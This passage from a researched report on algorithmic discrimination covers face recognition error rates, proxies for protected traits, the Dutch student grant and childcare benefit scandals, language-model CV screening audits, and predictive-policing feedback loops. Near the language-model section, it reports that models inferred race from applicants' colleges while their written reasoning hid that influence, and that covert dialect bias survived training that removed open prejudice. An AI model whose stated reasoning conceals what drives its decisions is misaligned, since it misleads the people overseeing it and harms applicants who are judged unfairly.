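Either set of changes takes him past 28,700. The individual steps are less certain than they look because the inputs interact, so changing them in a different order could give different numbers. The reporters also had to simulate the full list from the average and spread of the city's scores. Many people have scores near the middle, so a small change there can move someone thousands of places. Changing only gender shifted the average score by less than 0.02.

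### Face recognition

Face recognition is the best-documented case of unequal accuracy, although matching a face is not in itself profiling, because laboratories can measure its errors for each group directly. They can check whether two photographs show the same person, whereas nobody knows the true outcome for most people whom a fraud model scores.

Public concern grew after Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested commercial software for a related task, guessing gender from a photo. The software did much worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4 and 4.4 percent of the images in two common test sets, so a product could fail on them and still score well overall. Microsoft quickly improved its software by balancing the training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and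 the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

The American standards agency NIST has since tested hundreds of face recognition systems. In its results from March 2025, the most accurate system wrongly matched photos of two different West African women over 65 in about one in 50 comparisons, compared with about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. On average, the ten best systems made 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as many for women as for men. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that small groups give imprecise ratios and that wrongly labelled photos may be more common in some countries. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the federation that the racial difference in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5.

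The best face recognition systems' rate of missed matches fell by about two-thirds between 2020 and 2025, but the ratios of error rates between demographic groups did not always fall with it. These ratios shrank in successive versions from Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing, but grew in those from SenseTime. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that disparities remained in September 2026.

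NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes the two kinds of error to different causes. Missed matches depend heavily on the photograph, for example when poor lighting leaves dark skin underexposed or a camera looks up at a very tall person. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, and one possible reason is that the developer trained the system on too few faces from a group.

In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory tests systems for the police. It used photos of 401 volunteers to search for them among about 180,000 custody photos, with equal numbers from each ethnic group and sex. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec software behind the Police National Database. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers software that the Home Office, the interior ministry, had chosen for another matching service.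 Each company has its own scale for the threshold, the similarity above which the software reports a match.

| Software and threshold | Measure | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cognitec, 0.8 | Wrong match when the person is not in the database | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Cognitec, 0.9 | Right person found | 91% | 98% | 87% |
| Idemia, 3,500 | Wrong match when the person is not in the database | 0% | 0% | 0% |
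| Idemia, 7,727 | Right person found | 95.2% | 97.4% | 92.5% |

At Cognitec's looser threshold, the rate of wrong matches was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men, a difference that the combined figure hides. The figure for white people represents roughly one wrong match, so the exact ratio between the rates for Black and white people is unreliable, but the difference is far too large to be chance. At the stricter threshold there were no wrong matches, but the software missed more of the people it should have found. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The software was also an old version, and its maker told Biometric Update that later versions were much less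 biased (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

Idemia's software made no errors for any group at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981. This is strong evidence that large gaps between groups are avoidable with good photographs. Police often search with worse ones, and the Police National Database holds over 19 million custody photos, about a hundred times as many as the test used, which creates more chances of a false match.

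The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the newest British test, evaluates live cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. At a threshold of 55, only three volunteers set off false alerts, even with a watchlist of 180,000. The laboratory judged the system equitable at that threshold because the differences between groups were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. But three errors are too few to show that the groups have equal error rates. At a threshold of 50 the differences were significant, and the laboratory judged the system not equitable with a watchlist of 18,000.

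### What more data can repair

Collecting more data helps most when a group has few records and they are otherwise sound. Rotterdam, for example, could have investigated several hundred more young people at random. Giving more weight to its 52 existing cases would have added no information.

Equal numbers of faces from each group do not guarantee equal accuracy. One face dataset contained the same number of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but researchers later noticed that the Asian and Indian faces appeared larger in the pictures. The Federation of American Scientists also cites experiments in which balanced training data still gave unequal results, and some in which less balanced data gave fairer results. A developer must decide which groups to balance, since a dataset with enough "Asian" faces may still have very few Vietnamese ones.

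Adding more people to the data does not make the measurements of each person more accurate. With ten times as many applicants from group F, the employer could estimate the test's reliability of 0.4 more precisely, but would still predict 62 for someone who scored 80. More information about each person would help. If every applicant in F took six such tests with unrelated errors, the average of the six would have a reliability of 0.8, and an average score of 80 would give a prediction of 74. This works only if the errors are unrelated. If six interviewers shared a prejudice against F, their average rating would be more consistent than one interviewer's rating but just as unfair.

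## How models recover protected traits from other data

An employer who wants to treat groups E and F alike could delete the column that records each applicant's group. Many organisations do this with ethnicity or sex and consider the problem solved. Computer scientists call this approach fairness through unawareness. It rules out the crudest direct discrimination, but the remaining columns usually contain much of the same information, because addresses, names, schooling and working hours differ between groups. An input that carries information about a protected trait is called a proxy for that trait.

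### How weak clues add up

Suppose that 20 percent of the people in a postcode belong to group B and the rest to group A. One in 1,000 people in B has a certain surname, compared with one in 10,000 in A. If the postcode has 100,000 residents, about 20 of the 20,000 people in B have the surname, and about 8 of the 80,000 in A. The probability that someone with that surname and postcode belongs to B is therefore 20 in 28, or about 71 percent, compared with 20 percent based on the postcode alone.

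This is an application of Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × (how common the clue is in B ÷ how common it is in A)

The person's postcode gives odds of 1 to 4 that they are in group B. Their surname is ten times as common in B, so the odds become 10 to 4, or 71 percent. If they also went to a school that is four times as common among people in B, the odds rise to 10 to 1, or 91 percent. Weaker clues can have a similar effect when combined. Five facts that are each twice as common in B would multiply the odds by 32, turning 1 to 4 into 8 to 1, or 89 percent.

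The multiplication assumes that the clues are unrelated within each group. Real clues overlap, so the true probability is often less extreme. Even so, American researchers use surnames and neighbourhoods in this way to estimate people's ethnicity when nobody has recorded it.

A learned model can reflect a difference between groups without doing this calculation or containing a category that corresponds to B. Training gives weight to whatever combination of inputs helps predict the label. If the records show more overpayments in B, for whatever reason, combinations that are common in B will tend to get higher scores. Deleting surnames and postcodes as well helps only if the other inputs carry little information about the group, which is unlikely in a file like Rotterdam's, with 315 inputs.

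Sometimes one input is enough to indicate a protected trait. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) cite a Spanish pension case in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. The EU's Court of Justice found that treating part-time workers worse was indirect discrimination. More than 80 percent of part-time workers in Spain were women.

### When a proxy also predicts the outcome

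Two inputs can be equally good proxies for a group and still warrant different treatment. The benefit agency in the worked example has overpaid 100 of the 1,000 people in group A and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. It considers two inputs: whether a claimant's surname is on a list of names common in B, and whether the claimant works irregular hours. In this hypothetical case, each applies to 200 people in A and 600 in B. The table shows how many people with each characteristic the agency has overpaid.

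| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Surname on the list | 20 of 200 (10%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 140 of 800 (17.5%) |
| Other surname | 80 of 800 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 160 of 1,200 (13.3%) |
| Irregular hours | 60 of 200 (30%) | 180 of 600 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| Regular hours | 40 of 800 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 60 of 1,200 (5%) |

The surname predicts overpayment only through the group. Within both A and B, people with a listed surname have overpayments exactly as often as everyone else, so a model that included the group would give the surname no weight. A model without the group column can use only the rates in the last column of the table, so it assigns a risk of 17.5 percent to people with listed surnames and 13.3 percent to others. Deleting the group therefore gives the surname weight and harms the 200 people in A who have a listed surname, whose real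 rate is 10 percent.

Irregular hours predict overpayment equally well in both groups, perhaps because people whose pay changes every week make more reporting errors. The model would use this input even if group membership were also an input. But if the agency flagged everyone with irregular hours, it would flag 20 percent of A and 60 percent of B, the same shares as if it flagged everyone with a listed surname.

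The agency would lose little by dropping the surname. Dropping irregular hours is harder, because checking those 800 people would uncover 240 of the 300 overpayments, whereas 800 random checks would uncover about 120. But it would also mean checking 420 people in B whom the agency had paid correctly, compared with 140 in A. The agency can argue that it did not create the difference in working hours, though if employers' prejudice pushed people in B into unstable jobs, they can object that the checks add to that burden. Statistics can measure the overpayments found and the burden on each group, but cannot determine whether one justifies the other. Under EU law, the question is whether the agency has a legitimate aim and whether its means are appropriate and necessary. Necessity depends partly on the alternatives, such as a simpler form for reporting changes in hours.

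An agency may not know which kind of input it has. It cannot fill in the first two columns of the table if it never recorded who belongs to which group. It also needs reliable labels, because selective checks can make even a surname seem to predict overpayment within each group. Many inputs are a mixture, with some predictive value of their own and some that comes from their correlation with group membership.

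### The Dutch student grant checks

From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a risk profile with only three inputs: a student's type of education, their age and the distance between their address and their parents' home. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, worth about €200 more a month according to DutchNews.nl (2024), and some register a false address to get it. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents got more risk points. The profile was a simple rule without machine learning, and ethnicity was not an input. Holstege and colleagues report that it scored more than 350,000 students on a scale from 0 to 180. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk.

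The score was only the first of four steps, according to the minister's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024). DUO staff then reviewed the list and chose whom to visit. An outside firm visited each address and questioned neighbours, and DUO decided whether to reclaim the grant and impose a fine.

Journalists drew attention to the problem in June 2023. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023), they approached 70 lawyers, and 32 shared information on 376 court cases. The student had a migration background in 367 of them. DUO lost about a quarter of its court cases over the grant. This survey is weak evidence about who gets checked, because most of the lawyers did not share information and students who go to court may not be typical of those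 checked. Better evidence was hard to get at the time because DUO had no figures on its students' origins.

Statistics Netherlands supplied such figures in May 2024, for groups of students rather than individuals. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used them to follow students with a non-European migration background, meaning that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

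| Share with a non-European migration background | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All students with the grant | 22.0% | about 39% |
| Students whom the profile rated high risk | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Students whom staff chose for a check | 63.2% | 69.1% |

In 2014, staff chose 2,810 of about 249,000 students. They chose roughly 3.2 percent of those with a non-European background and 0.5 percent of those of Dutch origin. Students with a non-European background were also three times as likely to receive a visit that found no misuse. They made up 79 to 85 percent of the students who lodged objections in the four years examined, which broadly confirms what the lawyers had reported. DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin.

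#### How three inputs carried migration background

Education was the strongest proxy. In 2014, 63.3 percent of students at the two lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13.2 percent at university. The share was 42.1 percent among students living within a kilometre of their parents but not in the same postcode, and 11.1 percent among those living more than 50 kilometres away.

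These two clues overlap heavily. If they were unrelated within each group, Bayes' rule would give a probability of about 82 percent that a student at the lowest vocational levels who lived within a kilometre of their parents had a non-European background. The actual share was 57.5 percent. Distance made hardly any difference at these levels, and the share was still 53.5 percent among students who lived far away.

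Age worked in the opposite direction. Students with a non-European background were older on average, and the rule gave younger students more points, so age lowered their scores relative to other students'. The effect of removing one proxy depends on which others remain, and DUO would probably have widened the gap if it had deleted only age.

In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely to be rated high risk as students of Dutch origin, but this average hid differences within the group. Many had parents whose address DUO did not know, as is common among refugees, and the rule gave these students a score of zero. Students born in the Netherlands to a parent from outside Europe were still over-represented in the high-risk categories.

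#### What the staff added

The profile explains only part of the disparity. In 2014, 43.5 percent of students in the highest risk category had a non-European background, compared with 63.2 percent of the students staff actually picked. Among students rated high-risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be picked as those of Dutch origin.

Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but it did not investigate how the disparity arose at this step. It named the work instructions as a possible cause. Staff did not send investigators to student houses, and they considered how many people lived at an address relative to its size and whether the student lived with relatives. DutchNews.nl notes that living with a brother or an aunt counted as a risk even though such students were entitled to the grant. Such rules can act as proxies just as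 the inputs to a score can, and an audit of the software alone would have missed them.

#### Whether the inputs predicted misuse

Distance was harder to judge than the other inputs because it was the only one that Algorithm Audit's tests on random samples from 2014 and 2017 supported at all. According to Ministerie van OCW, it seemed to have some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher professional and university education. A link is plausible, since someone who secretly lives at home may find it easiest to borrow an address nearby. But the rule also gave vocational students points for distance, although the samples did not show that distance was predictive for them.

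The samples were too small to show whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. DUO's own records could not show this either, because DUO had checked these students much more than others.

The case was also a test of what an agency can do without data on ethnicity. Holstege and colleagues used software that repeatedly splits students into clusters with similar characteristics, at each step dividing the cluster in which the high-risk ratings vary most. For 2014 it found three clusters, in which the profile rated 50, 19 and 3 percent of students as high risk, and an estimated 41, 17 and 10 percent had a non-European background. The match is encouraging, but the clusters were almost bound to differ in their risk ratings, because the software formed them from the same three inputs that determined the score. Only the official statistics showed that the clusters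 were related to migration. Holstege and colleagues therefore present the method as a starting point for human experts.

#### Apology and repayment

The minister stopped the risk-based selection in June 2023, and the government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. In November 2024, the Dutch data protection authority found the algorithm discriminatory and therefore unlawful. Computable reports that the authority saw no objective justification for the criteria. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* concluded that the system also discriminated by socio-economic status.

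On 29 October 2024, a court in Overijssel threw out one of DUO's decisions. It ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully, because the selection of the student was indirectly discriminatory, and there was no other evidence. The minister expected other courts to follow and decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand since 2012, which affected about 10,000 students and would cost more than €47 million before administrative expenses. The minister acknowledged that some of the money will go to students who cheated, because DUO can no longer lawfully establish who they were.

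In a second letter, Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), the minister accepted that the state is also liable for damage. DUO had selected nearly 25,000 students for visits. It will offer €2,000 plus interest to those it penalised, who can ask for an individual assessment instead. It will offer €500 to about 12,000 students whom investigators visited without consequences. The scheme will cost about €80 million, half of it for administration, and should finish in 2030.

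DUO began repayments in September 2025. It now checks students at random and has tried asking them for a document, such as a rental contract, before visiting their homes. Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) reports that many students sent in the proof. If documents can settle most cases, it is harder to argue that a profile using distance is necessary. The ministry still wants a new risk model that is effective and does not discriminate, even indirectly, but says it lacks enough clean, reliable data from past checks to validate one.

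### Language models that read applications

It took years to recognise the proxies in a rule with three inputs. A language model given a CV or cover letter has no fixed list of inputs. It processes the whole text, including the applicant's name, dialect, colleges, clubs and career breaks, and nobody decides which of these should count. Older software had the same weakness. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Rejected applicants have since sued a supplier of screening software in *Mobley v. Workday*.

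Researchers usually test language models for discrimination by giving them the same CV under different names. Any systematic difference in the results must come from the name. This test is narrower than counterfactual fairness, which requires a model to treat an applicant as it would have if they had belonged to another group. Belonging to another group could have changed much more about the applicant than their name.

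Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can rank CVs by how closely they match a job description. They combined more than 500 real CVs with 120 first names typical of Black or White men or women, and compared them with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85.1 percent of the tests and female-associated names in 11.1 percent. They never favoured Black men's names over White men's. These percentages count statistically significant differences, which can be small when there are millions of comparisons. They do not mean that a White applicant had an 85 percent chance of beating an equally qualified Black one.

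A model can also infer group membership from the way someone writes. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave five models texts in African American English and standard American English, some of them matched in meaning, and asked about the writers without mentioning race. The models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the conviction rate was 68.7 percent for speakers of African American English and 62.1 percent for speakers of standard American English. When the models had to sentence a murderer to either life imprisonment or death, the rate of death sentences was 27.7 percent for speakers of African American English and 22.8 percent for speakers of standard American English.

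When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the newer models gave much more favourable answers. Training on human feedback had reduced open prejudice but not the reaction to dialect, so a developer who tested only for open prejudice could easily have believed the problem was gone. The findings apply less to ordinary CVs, which people tend to write in standard English, than to interview transcripts or chats with a recruiting bot.

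Audits published in 2025 do not show one consistent direction of bias. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names and qualifications. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, while Black men scored lower. At a given cut-off, these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. An average over all Black applicants, or over all men, would have obscured the lower scores of Black men.

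Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and swapped the names so that each CV appeared with both. The models chose the candidate with the woman's name 56.9 percent of the time, but the gap almost vanished when they rated one CV at a time. In the pairs, they also chose whichever candidate came first in the prompt 63.5 percent of the time, a larger effect than that of gender.

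Results also depend on how realistic the test is. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that simple instructions not to discriminate removed the bias in the sparse prompts that earlier tests had used. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. The differences favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, the reverse of what Wilson and Caliskan had found. The two studies used different kinds of models and different tasks, so they do not show that the bias reversed within the same systems. Developers have released newer models since these audits, and an employer would have to test its own model with its own prompt to know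 which groups it favours.

Removing names from CVs would not be enough to hide applicants' race from a model. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer race from the colleges applicants had attended, and that this affected their decisions. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this influence.

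## How scores become decisions and decisions become new data

Staff numbers often determine how high a risk score must be to trigger a check. According to a letter to the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021), the tax authority's benefits office gave its staff the applications with the highest risk scores each month, as many as they had time to check. A family's chance of being checked therefore depended on its own application, other applicants' scores, and how many officials were available.

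The consequences of a flag matter as much as the threshold. The hypothetical agency in the worked example wrongly flags 50 people in group A and 100 in group B. If it sends each of them a letter that takes an hour to answer, the people in B spend 100 hours in total responding. If it instead stops their benefits of €800 a month for three months while it investigates, it wrongly withholds €240,000 from people in B and €120,000 from people in A.

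### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands pays part of working parents' childcare costs, from a third for families with high incomes to 96 percent for some with low incomes. About 583,000 households received this benefit when the privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, carried out its investigation. The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the final amount later. Because it covers a larger share of poorer families' costs, they have more to repay if it decides they were not entitled to the money.

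From 2011 the Dutch government took an increasingly hard line on childcare benefit fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and demanded repayments that could easily reach tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their homes, and some broke up under the stress. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

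Between April 2013 and November 2019, the benefits office used a "risk classification model" to choose which new applications and changes its staff should check. The model covered childcare and housing benefits. Analysts chose the inputs, and the model repeatedly recalculated their weights as staff added new examples of correct and incorrect applications. The inputs also affected one another's weights, so the government could not say afterwards how much any single input had contributed to the scores over time.

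#### The role of nationality

One input recorded whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and the answer affected the score. The government told Amnesty International that using this input did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to accept, even though the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities.

Officials also used nationality outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The tax authority should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014, but in May 2018 it still had them for more than 1.4 million people, as NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported.

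The regulator found in July 2020 that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The office permanently stopped using the model that month, five months after a court halted SyRI, another Dutch system for detecting fraud. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

Deleting the citizenship input would not have made selection equal. A government analysis from April 2022, summarised by the Tweede Kamer, found that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those selected. Its annex, *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, shows that only 23 percent of selected childcare applicants had a partner, compared with 86 percent of all applicants. Most of those selected scored high on several inputs,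 so changing one input would probably have left them in the highest risk group.

#### What caseworkers saw and did

Officials did not know the reasons for a high score. They asked the parents for evidence of their working hours, payments to the childcare provider and other details, sometimes covering a long period. Parents who asked what was missing often got no answer.

Until October 2019, officials applied the rules on an all-or-nothing basis. If a family had received €15,000 and failed to pay €200 of its own share of the childcare bill, officials could treat the whole claim as unjustified and demand all €15,000. According to Amnesty International, the office also assumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence" when parents it had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000. A large debt caused by a small mistake could therefore count as evidence of bad faith. Parents given this second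 label could not repay in instalments adapted to their income.

The tax authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to keep demanding repayments.

### Separating the model from the officials

The model was used for two benefits, which allows a rough comparison of the same kind of selection with different stakes. The figures come from *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which covers 2014 to 2019.

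| After selection by the model | Housing benefit | Childcare benefit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases selected | 66,828 | 26,054 |
| Benefit reduced or stopped | 68% | 63% |
| Average change in the yearly amount | −€896 | −€4,488 |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 0.9% | 11.8% |

Officials reduced or stopped the two benefits about equally often, but families receiving childcare benefit lost five times as much on average. The label was about 13 times as common in childcare cases, possibly because these families' larger debts more often exceeded the limit at which the office applied it.

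The high share of reductions does not show that the model was good at finding fraud. Officials stopped 10,181 childcare benefits. In 6,699 of these cases, they had requested evidence but had not sent the reminder that the law required if parents did not respond or sent incomplete information. Some of these families may simply have missed a letter.

The benefits office later tested whether its staff had treated people selected by the model more harshly than others. Its study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Eerste Kamer, 2024), compared 600 childcare cases selected by the model with 600 that staff had checked because the benefit was large. Excluding cases chosen because the parents were known victims, the study found that the government had recognised the parents as victims in 146 of 500 model cases and 145 of 500 comparison cases. Officials sent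 reminders more often in the model cases, but they also marked these families for future extra checks more often.

The office's own employees reviewed the files, although two outside professors validated the design and results. The comparison suggests that the severity came from the law and the officials applying it. The review did not examine whether the model had been right to select anyone, so the comparison does not show whether selection was fair. If everyone selected faces a harsh procedure, groups that are selected more often will suffer more of the harm.

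Most victims probably came into contact with this procedure in ways other than being selected by the model. By early 2024, the government had recognised, at least provisionally, 4,451 of the 20,022 childcare applicants the model selected as victims. That is about a tenth of the 43,753 victims it had recognised by the end of 2025. The real share may be somewhat higher, because recognition continued after the first count, which also left out 2013. A separate fraud team, CAF, which did not use the model, investigated childcare providers and often had their customers checked too.

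### Compensation

Almost 69,600 parents applied for compensation. State secretary Palmen (2026) reports in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* that the minimum is €30,000 and that the average award was €40,418 by the end of 2025. The government had paid more than €1.7 billion by then (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

The number of recognised victims may be higher than the number of parents the tax authority wronged. Sources involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The ministry is not asking them to repay the compensation. Internal warnings had gone unheeded, and the extra cases delayed help for others.

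Many parents are still waiting for compensation for additional damage. One foundation was settling about 300 such claims a month in September 2026, but needs to settle at least 675 a month to meet the government's target for the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). The government had also promised to reassess the cases of victims' children who had been taken into care, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the reassessments were not going ahead for now. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim. Members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti have asked the government about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

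### Whether reviewers correct a biased score

An official reviewed every case that the Dutch model selected. European law treats human involvement as a safeguard, but experiments give mixed evidence on how well it works.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, found that 1,400 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

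People can also follow a score selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants did not trust an algorithm more than a human expert. But in the second experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow negative advice about someone from an ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. That experiment took place shortly after the childcare affair became a national scandal, which may have made them more careful.

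Human review had better results in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) estimated that following the score alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 percent.

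These workers had information that the model lacked, including what the caller had said, and they could disagree with the score. The Dutch officials had the parents' documents, but they received no explanation of the score and had to follow strict rules about what to do with a mistake. They could tell whether an application was correct, but not whether the model was sending them too many single parents or foreigners, because they saw only the cases it selected.

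### How checks become training data

The Dutch officials' conclusions also went back into the model. The office kept a watch list of people it suspected of fraud, and staff checked every new application or change they submitted. The office then used the results as examples of correct and incorrect applications. People on the list therefore supplied more examples than others, and under the all-or-nothing rule a trivial omission could count as an incorrect application. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. Nobody has measured how much it changed the scores.

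*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this mechanism with a model of police patrols in a city. An urn holds balls of two colours, one colour for each of the city's two districts, and each ball represents a recorded incident. Every day, the police draw a ball at random, send a patrol to the district of that colour and put the ball back. If the patrol discovers an incident, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes that district slightly more likely to get the next patrol.

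Suppose both districts have the same amount of crime, but the urn starts with 60 balls for district 1 and 40 for district 2, perhaps because of past policing. District 1 will get 60 percent of patrols on average, however long the process continues. Chance makes its long-term share vary between runs, but the share will usually fall between 50 and 70 percent. More data does not correct the initial error, because each district supplies data in proportion to the patrols it already gets.

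If patrols discover incidents even slightly more often in one district than in the other, that district eventually gets nearly all the patrols. The table gives approximate results for a hypothetical city that starts with 50 balls for each district. A patrol finds an incident 20 percent of the time in district 1 and 10 percent in district 2.

| Patrols so far | Balls for district 1 | Balls for district 2 | Chance that district 1 gets the next patrol |
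|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 3,300 | 500 | 158 | 76% |
| 29,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 91% |
| 265,000 | 50,000 | 1,581 | 97% |

District 1 has twice as much crime as district 2, so a proportional split would give it 67 percent of patrols. It gets more because its higher discovery rate is multiplied by its growing share of patrols. The shift is slow here, but a police force that always patrolled the district with the most records would immediately send every patrol to one district. A single extra record on the first day could then determine which district that was.

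Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards some discoveries. When a patrol finds an incident, the police add a ball only with a probability equal to the other district's share of the balls in the urn. If district 1 has 91 percent of the balls, they count 9 percent of the incidents found there and 91 percent of those found in district 2. This cancels the effect of unequal patrols, and district 1's share moves towards 67 percent. Incidents reported by residents do not depend on where the police are, so they also weaken the loop, but they do not necessarily remove it.

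### Whether real policing behaves this way

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, applied a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime prediction software, to police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. For comparison, they used a national health survey and population data to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, while police records were concentrated in a few mostly non-white, low-income areas. The algorithm sent simulated patrols mainly to those areas. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the survey suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates.

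The researchers then assumed that patrols increased recorded crime by 20 percent wherever they went. The algorithm assigned an increasingly high probability to these places having the most crime. This result depends on the assumption, whereas the first requires only that the original records were skewed.

In *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights simulated a wider range of conditions. Feedback loops formed more easily when residents of some areas reported less crime, when patrols could detect some offences more easily than others, and when the prediction model reacted too strongly to small patterns. Techniques that keep a model from making extreme predictions slowed the process. Like the urn model, these simulations show what could happen under stated conditions, but not how often it happens in practice.

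PredPol objected that it did not use its software to predict drug crimes. It relied on offences such as burglary and car theft, which victims usually report. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) examined a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which officers followed either the algorithm's predictions or those of human crime analysts. Ethnic groups' shares of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, but the random assignment makes the trial stronger evidence on actual arrests than a simulation. But the trial compared the algorithm only with existing practice, which could itself have been biased, and it provides little evidence about what would happen over many years of retraining.

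Victims' reports can also bias predictions. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used survey data from Bogotá to show that predictions can miss high-crime areas where fewer victims go to the police (*The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, 2021). Sankin, Mehrotra and colleagues analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol made for 38 American police forces, and found that the software most heavily targeted neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and poor residents (*Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*, 2021). Their analysis shows that the predictions were unequal in practice, but not that patrols increased the inequality. To test whether patrols did so, researchers would need records of where officers went and how the predictions changed as a result, and a measure of crime that did not depend on the police.

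### Who sees a job or housing advert

Online advertising can form a similar loop with clicks instead of arrests. An advertiser chooses an audience, but the platform decides who within it sees the advert. Facebook does this through an auction based on the advertiser's bid, the advert's quality and the predicted chance that a user will respond.

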